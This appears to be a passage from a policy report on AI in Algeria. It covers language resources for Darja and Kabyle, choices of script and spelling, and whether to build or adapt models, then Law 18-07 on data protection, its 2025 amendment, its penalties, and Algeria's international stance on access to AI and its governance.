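Kabyle has the longest record of the Algerian varieties, largely thanks to volunteers. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes a Mozilla project in which volunteers record sentences and check each other's recordings. In an early experiment, the team took an English speech recogniser and retrained it on twelve other languages, including Kabyle. This cut the character error rate by an average of about 6 points, but the gains varied so much between languages that the average is a poor guide to the result for Kabyle.

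Meta's 2022 translation model, No Language Left Behind (NLLB), and its test set, FLORES-200, also cover Kabyle. The test set doesn't include Algerian Arabic, even though far more people speak it than Kabyle.

Both projects predate today's chatbots. The 2026 tests by Al Kautsar and by Sullivan cover only Arabic, and published scores for current large models on Kabyle or Chaoui are hard to find. A good first test would have Kabyle speakers judge translations and answers in each script people use.

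New data comes largely from Morocco. *TutlAit v1* (Chadi, Ait El Arbi and colleagues, 2026) contains about 20 hours of Tamazight speech collected there, but only 28 of its more than 13,000 recordings are in Kabyle. The recordings are paired with text in standard Arabic instead of Tamazight, which suits a service that translates spoken Tamazight into written Arabic for an official. This avoids having to choose a script for Tamazight, but a model can't learn to write Tamazight from them.

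### Who does the work

Algerian universities have done important work on Darja, often with partners abroad. DziriBERT has four authors, two at the University of Sétif, one at the University of Oulu in Finland, and Abdaoui, who worked for the company Geotrend during the project. Researchers at the University of Annaba and at CRSTDLA, the state research centre for the Arabic language, worked on PADIC with colleagues in France and Tunisia.

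Much of the remaining work used Algerian data but was done outside Algeria. Riabi and colleagues were at Inria, the French computing research institute, Sullivan and colleagues were at the University of British Columbia in Canada, and most of the team behind the 2026 dialogue test was at Mohamed bin Zayed University in Abu Dhabi. Algerians often take part, either as researchers living abroad or as hired annotators, but research groups outside Algeria decide what to collect and test. These projects usually treat Algerian Arabic as one dialect among many, and it can miss checks that Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic gets.

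ENSIA teaches language processing, but it did not lead work on any of the datasets or tests described here, most of which began before it had graduates. The High Commission for Amazighity, a state body founded in 1995 to promote Tamazight, is an obvious source of reliable texts and vocabulary. Its future role in the strategy's committee on large language models is unclear. So far, volunteers seem to have done more than the state to get Kabyle into speech technology.

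### Which spelling, and which script?

People who work on Darja disagree about whether to standardise its spelling. Houda Saadane and Nizar Habash proposed a standard spelling for Algerian Arabic in 2015. Consistent spelling helps a model learn more from a small dataset and makes scores fairer. Opponents argue that users won't follow a standard, so a model trained only on standardised text will handle real messages poorly. DziriBERT's training on raw tweets supports this view. A sensible compromise is to keep the original text and add a standardised version beside it. Another approach is to list the spelling variants. Algerian researchers did this in a lexicon of 25,086 Arabizi words with French translations, adding spellings that sound the same.

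People disagree about which script to use for Tamazight, for reasons of identity as well as convenience. The state news agency, APS, publishes it in Tifinagh, Latin and Arabic letters. Supporters of Latin letters point out that most modern Kabyle writing already uses them, which makes them the practical choice for training a model. Tifinagh is a Berber script, so it has the strongest historical claim, and Morocco uses it officially. Those who prefer Arabic letters argue that every Algerian pupil can read them and that they bring the two official languages closer together.

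Software can convert between Latin and Tifinagh fairly easily if the spelling is consistent, so a model could be trained on text in one script and display its output in the other. Differences between varieties of Tamazight are a bigger obstacle. A single standard Tamazight would let schools and developers pool texts, but it could leave many speakers with a language that nobody in their family uses. The constitution refers to all varieties, which favours supporting several. *Awal* (2025), which describes a community project for Tamazight technology, treats both the scripts and the varieties as complications.

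### Build a model or adapt one?

If Algeria trained its own model from scratch, it could control what goes into the model and design it around Darja, French and Arabizi. DziriBERT's results on Arabizi are the best Algerian evidence for this approach. But DziriBERT was trained on about 20 million word pieces, and modern chatbots need trillions. There is probably not enough Algerian text to train a chatbot on that text alone.

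Adapting an open model is much cheaper and would still fit the sovereign-model plan. In an encouraging recent example from Mauritania, *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, the country's Arabic dialect, that beat Google's Gemma 4 E4B by 3.8 points on a variant of BLEU when translating from English. For translation into English, the Hassaniya model or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite came first, depending on the measure.

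Adapting a model can fail to improve its Algerian if Algerian is only a small part of the training data. Al Kautsar and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B extra training on dialogues from their 13 countries. The detector then recognised 56.3% of its Moroccan replies, up from 18.2%, but only 1.2% of its Algerian replies, down from 8.2%. The detector may be unreliable on Algerian, but the quality score GPT-5 gave the Algerian replies did not improve either.

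Developers can also push a model towards a dialect without retraining it. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's internal activity differs between dialect sentences and their standard Arabic equivalents, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This moved two Arabic models towards Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, although pushing too hard made the Moroccan text worse. They did not test Algerian. The measured difference stabilised after about 4,000 sentence pairs, and PADIC has 6,400, so an Algerian team could try this with existing public data.

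Adapting an open model and spending the savings on Algerian data looks like the better choice. Morocco is further along with its own dialect. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic models, describes a training set of 458,000 instructions in Moroccan Arabic. Le Matin's *Le Maroc et Mistral développent des outils d’intelligence artificielle en darija* (2026) reports that the Moroccan digital ministry and the French company Mistral are developing two models for the dialect, and the government portal Maroc.ma announced the partnership's first results as open source. Algerian engineers could try these tools. The speech results suggest that Moroccan data would give them a useful start, but they would need plenty of Algerian examples to keep the model from answering in Moroccan Arabic.

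## What rules does Algeria apply to AI at home, and what does it ask for abroad?

Algeria does not appear to have a law specifically on AI. The main law that applies is Law 18-07 of 2018, which protects personal data whatever technology handles it. Abroad, Algerian officials have asked for access to AI technology, help with training, and a say for developing countries in how the world governs AI.

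### Is there an AI law?

The best evidence that Algeria has no AI law is what officials cite when they describe the country's rules. In Shanghai in July 2026, Meriem Benmouloud, the High Commissioner for Digitalisation, pointed to the data protection law and said that Algeria was ready to enact another law, on digitalisation, according to a state news agency dispatch carried by allAfrica. That law would establish the principles of open data and open-source software, so it seems to concern the reuse of data and code more than the behaviour of AI models.

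Eight months earlier, Gaham (2025) wrote in *Contribution by Algeria*, a submission to the United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development, that rules and institutions "must evolve alongside AI development". Gaham advises the minister responsible for start-ups. Neither official mentioned an AI bill, but a ministry could still be drafting one, since regulation is one of the strategy's pillars.

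In November 2025, Gaham described the strategy as "in the process of adoption". Benmouloud described it as still being drawn up on 19 July 2026, so the Council of Ministers probably did not adopt it at its meeting a week earlier, on 12 July.

### Consent, declarations and permits

*Loi n° 18-07 du 25 Ramadhan 1439 correspondant au 10 juin 2018* (Journal officiel de la République algérienne, 2018) covers any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. Most duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data.

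A controller needs a person's express consent to process their personal data, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Of the six exceptions, two cover emergencies in which someone's life or vital interests are at stake. The other four cover legal obligations, contracts with the person, public-interest tasks and the controller's legitimate interests, as long as these respect the person's own interests and rights. The last two are broad enough that a ministry could often rely on its public task and a company on its legitimate interests, so the consent requirement is probably weaker in practice than it looks.

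The limits on reusing data may be a bigger obstacle for AI developers. Controllers must collect data for specific purposes and may not later use it in ways that conflict with those purposes. A company that kept customers' messages to handle complaints can't assume it may train a model on them.

Before processing personal data, the controller must also file a declaration with the national data protection authority, the ANPDP. The ANPDP issues a receipt within 48 hours, and processing can begin as soon as the controller has it. If the ANPDP sees obvious dangers to privacy or other rights, it has ten days to require a permit instead. It then has two months to decide on the permit, and its president can extend this by another two. If the ANPDP doesn't answer in time, the permit counts as refused. This default is cautious, but it lets a slow authority block a project without giving a reason.

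Public bodies need a permit to link files that serve different public interests. The national social map that President Tebboune ordered in June 2026 may well need one if it joins records from several ministries.

The French and Arabic versions differ on whether other laws can override these requirements. In French, they apply "notwithstanding any contrary legislative provision". In *القانون 18-07* (2018), an unofficial Arabic text that includes the 2025 changes, they apply unless another legal text provides otherwise. The Arabic text does not mark this article as amended, so the conflict probably dates from 2018. Arabic is the language of Algerian legislation, so the Arabic wording is likely to prevail. If so, a later law could exempt some government AI systems from the ANPDP's checks.

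Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. The law bans its use unless an exception applies, such as express consent or a permit. Another exception covers data that people have plainly made public, if their statements imply consent. These rules affect anyone who collects social media posts to train a model in Darja, because many posts reveal political or religious views, and posting an opinion publicly does not obviously imply consent to its use in AI training.

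### Penalties

Many breaches of the law are crimes. These are the ones most relevant to AI:

| Offence | Prison | Fine (dinars) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing without consent or another legal ground | 1–3 years | 100,000–300,000 |
| Processing without a declaration or required permit | 2–5 years | 200,000–500,000 |
| Unlawful processing of sensitive data | 2–5 years | 200,000–500,000 |
| Using data for a purpose other than the one declared or authorised | 6 months–1 year, or a fine alone | 60,000–100,000 |
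| Unlawful transfer abroad | 1–5 years | 500,000–1,000,000 |

Penalties double for repeat offences. The ANPDP can also issue warnings, withdraw a receipt or permit, and fine a controller 500,000 dinars for refusing people their rights without good reason. *Personal Data Protection*, by the law firm Gide, puts the maximum criminal fine at 500,000 dinars, but the law's article on transfers allows up to 1 million, about 7,400 US dollars. Such a fine would be negligible for a large foreign technology company, but the threat of prison is much more serious for the founder of a small Algerian one.

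### The ANPDP and the 2025 amendment

The law took five years to take practical effect because it depended on an authority that did not yet exist. According to the law firm CMS, the ANPDP's president and members were appointed on 18 May 2022 and took office on 11 August. Existing data users then had a year to comply, and the law has applied since August 2023. In July 2023, the ANPDP was still setting up its national register of data files, according to Gide's *Data Protection* (2023).

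The ANPDP is independent by law, but seven of its sixteen members represent ministries, including defence and the interior, and the president appoints all sixteen by decree. This could make it harder for the authority to challenge AI projects run by the state, which holds some of the largest collections of personal data in the country.

Law 25-11 amended the data protection rules on 24 July 2025. It appeared in issue 48 of the official gazette, according to Algeria Invest's *Laws on money laundering, terrorist financing and personal data processing* (2025). Controllers must now appoint a data protection officer, keep a register of their data processing, and automatically log each operation. The log must show when and why someone used the data and, where possible, who they were. The ANPDP is also to have regional offices for inspections.

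The amendment also extended the law's coverage of the police and criminal courts. The 2018 text excluded data used to prevent or prosecute crime, though it restricted who could handle criminal records. Law 25-11 repealed this exclusion and added Title V bis, a separate part on criminal justice. Police still don't need consent, and they can delay or refuse access to data to protect an investigation. Foughali (2026), in *Recent Developments in the Protection of Personal Data under Law 25/11*, points out that people have no right to object in this area. Data relating to defence and national security remains outside the law.

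### Can a computer decide alone?

The most important change for AI concerns automated decisions. Article 11 of the 2018 law barred decisions with legal effects on a person if they were based solely on automated processing that profiled the person or assessed their personality. It made an exception for contracts if the person had a chance to comment, so a bank could let software refuse a loan as long as the applicant could respond.

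Law 25-11 repealed Article 11 and moved almost the same words into Title V bis, which deals with criminal justice. If the title limits the rule's scope, the protection no longer covers the loan applicant. But the new article still refers to any other decision with legal effects, and it keeps the exception for contracts, which makes little sense in criminal justice. The legislature may have put a general rule in the wrong place. Until a court or the ANPDP settles the point, companies can't be sure the rule still binds them.

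Even on the wider reading, the protection covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably doesn't apply when an official reviews a program's recommendation before signing it. It may also not cover software that calculates a tax bill from income figures, because such software doesn't assess anyone's personality.

It is also unclear whether two other safeguards in Title V bis apply generally or only to criminal justice. One requires a controller to assess the risks before starting processing that is likely to endanger people's rights, particularly if it uses new technologies. The other gives a controller five days to tell the ANPDP about a data breach. CMS treats both as general duties, while Foughali links them to criminal justice. The heading of Title V bis supports Foughali's reading, but one of the law's general articles lists advice on these risk assessments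 among the data protection officer's tasks, which supports CMS's. Foughali gives AI as an example of processing that needs an assessment, although the law mentions only "new technologies".

The ANPDP has started to explain how the law applies in practice. Gide lists four decisions from December 2025 to May 2026, on data protection officers, drug tests for job applicants, cameras at work and biometric attendance checks. None is about AI, though the last comes closest because some attendance systems use AI to recognise faces. Employers need a permit for biometric attendance systems but not their employees' consent, and they may keep the data only while the person works for them.

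### A start-up with a foreign chatbot

Suppose an Algerian online shop sends its customers' messages to a chatbot hosted abroad. The shop is the controller, and the chatbot company is its "processor", meaning it handles the data on the shop's behalf.

The shop first needs a legal ground for processing customers' messages. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the contract provides that ground, because answering is part of it. The shop must tell customers what it does with their messages, who receives them and that the data leaves the country. It then has to file a declaration listing the types of data, the recipients, how long it will keep the data and what it plans to send abroad. The receipt for this declaration allows the shop to start processing, but doesn't settle whether it can send messages abroad.

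A transfer normally needs the ANPDP's permission, and the ANPDP must be satisfied that the destination country protects privacy well enough. Gide reads the law as waiving the need for permission in some cases, for instance if the customer expressly agrees or the transfer is necessary for the contract. The shop would struggle to show that a foreign chatbot is necessary if its own staff could answer, so express consent is probably its best option. But a customer can consent only for herself, not for a brother whose address and phone number she gives for a delivery. The exceptions do not apply if a transfer could harm public security or the state's vital interests.

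The contract with the chatbot company must require it to keep the data secure and act only on the shop's instructions. Terms that let the company train its own models on the messages would be hard to reconcile with this. Deleting customers' names may not be enough to avoid these rules, because an order number can still identify someone. If a customer mentions an illness to explain a return, the message contains sensitive data.

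The shop also needs a data protection officer, a register and an automatic log. That is a lot for a company with three employees, although several controllers may share one officer. Running an open model on a server in Algeria would remove the transfer problem but none of the other duties. Avoiding transfers would give start-ups a legal reason to use national data centres, if these have room.

### What the law leaves uncovered

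Law 18-07 deals with personal data, so many of the risks of AI fall outside it. It does not require developers to test a model before release, tell users that they are talking to a machine or report dangerous behaviour. For example, the higher education ministry is preparing a language model for tax law. If the model gives wrong advice based only on official texts, Law 18-07 hardly applies. Someone who loses money as a result might get help from general civil or criminal law, but would have to fit their case into rules written for other situations.

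The law also has limited reach abroad. It applies to controllers based in Algeria or in a country whose data protection law Algeria recognises as equivalent, and to those that use equipment in Algeria. It may not cover a company elsewhere that trains a model on Algerians' public posts using only its own servers outside Algeria.

### Access, training and a tax

Algeria's international statements focus much more on who gets to use AI. At a conference on AI governance in Shanghai in July 2024, higher education minister Kamel Baddari proposed principles that began with fair access to AI and its benefits for all countries. The University of M'sila's *High-Level International Conference on Artificial Intelligence Governance for the Greater Good* (2024) reports that he also called for ethical use, a trained workforce, respect for intellectual property and AI that adapts to different cultures.

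Gaham gave the UN commission a more detailed list of requests in November 2025. Gaham argued that a few countries and private companies control the most advanced tools, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. The requests were for the commission to support technology transfer, a network of innovation centres and a "universal AI curriculum" with an online platform for courses and code.

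The submission's most distinctive idea is a "Digital Divide Tax" on large international digital transactions, which would fund innovation credits for joint projects in less developed countries. The tax would give poorer countries a steadier source of funds than voluntary aid, and it would fall on the kind of business that has gained most from digital technology. But the countries where large technology companies are based would have to cooperate, and companies might pass the cost on to customers, including those in poor countries. The submission doesn't specify a rate, a threshold or who would collect the tax.

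Algeria's request for help with training is the one that best matches what it does at home, because it already pays for ENSIA and other training programmes. Its position on access to foreign AI is less consistent. Gaham's submission includes foreign cloud services among the options for building computing capacity, but Algerian law makes sending personal data to them slow and legally risky. The government can defend those limits on privacy grounds, but because of them, better access to foreign AI would not automatically help an Algerian hospital or shop.

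### A voice for developing countries

Baddari's 2024 principles included a role for emerging countries in international decisions on AI. Two years later, Benmouloud signed the agreement creating the World AI Organisation in Shanghai on behalf of President Tebboune, making Algeria a founding member. Benmouloud said that AI governance should rest on cooperation, equal opportunity and respect for state sovereignty, and promised that Algeria would help develop policies and standards. Founding members can usually shape an organisation's rules before others join, so signing was a more concrete step than a speech. allAfrica's report does not cover how the organisation will vote or whether its standards will be binding.

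Benmouloud also said that AI should reflect humanity's cultural and linguistic diversity. Algeria has a strong case because speech recognition works so badly for Darja, but the state has left much of the work on Kabyle to volunteers. Similarly, Benmouloud promoted open data, but Algeria's AI strategy still seems to be unpublished.

In Africa, Algeria presents itself as an organiser. Gaham says that ministers meeting in Algiers for the 2023 African Start-up Conference adopted an African framework for public policies on AI, and that Algeria supports harmonised strategies and African start-ups. This is Algeria's own account of its influence. In Accra in July 2024, the African Union adopted a separate continental AI strategy to guide how its members use AI for development and manage its risks. Because the strategy is a common text of all the member states, it does not show what Algeria argued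 for, and neither do joint decisions of the union's Peace and Security Council.

### Weapons and loss of control

Algeria discussed the security risks of AI most directly at the annual conference on the Chemical Weapons Convention in The Hague in November 2024. *Statement of H.E. Ambassador Salima Abdelhak* (2024) called AI a potential "strategic ally" in carrying out the treaty, one that could improve inspections, make the chemical industry safer and help analyse documents. But it also said AI could help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, develop and use chemical weapons.

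Abdelhak suggested discussing AI's benefits under international cooperation and its risks in the working group on terrorism. Each subject would then go to people who know it well. But governments can misuse AI too, and a group on terrorism is a poor place to discuss that. Separating the discussions could also make it easier to miss that the same chemistry model may help both an inspector and an attacker.

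None of these four statements, made in Shanghai, in The Hague and in the submission to the UN commission, includes a call for limits on how armies use AI, but they don't settle Algeria's position. The proper evidence on military use is Algeria's speeches and votes in the Security Council and the General Assembly. Algeria sat on the Council in 2024 and 2025, when the Council debated AI, and the Assembly has dealt with military AI and autonomous weapons in separate resolutions. At home, Law 18-07 places no limits on military AI because it exempts defence data.

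The four statements do not mention loss of control either, the risk that an advanced AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Benmouloud said the national strategy should ensure "safe, ethical and reliable" technology, a phrase that could cover this risk, but went on to speak of sovereignty, data protection and responsible use. A failure in one of the most powerful models could affect the countries that use it as well as the one that built it, and Algeria wants more access to these models, though it may see loss of control as a problem for the few countries that build them. As a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, Algeria could ask that developers share safety test results and incident reports with every country that uses their systems, which would fit its existing demand for equal treatment.
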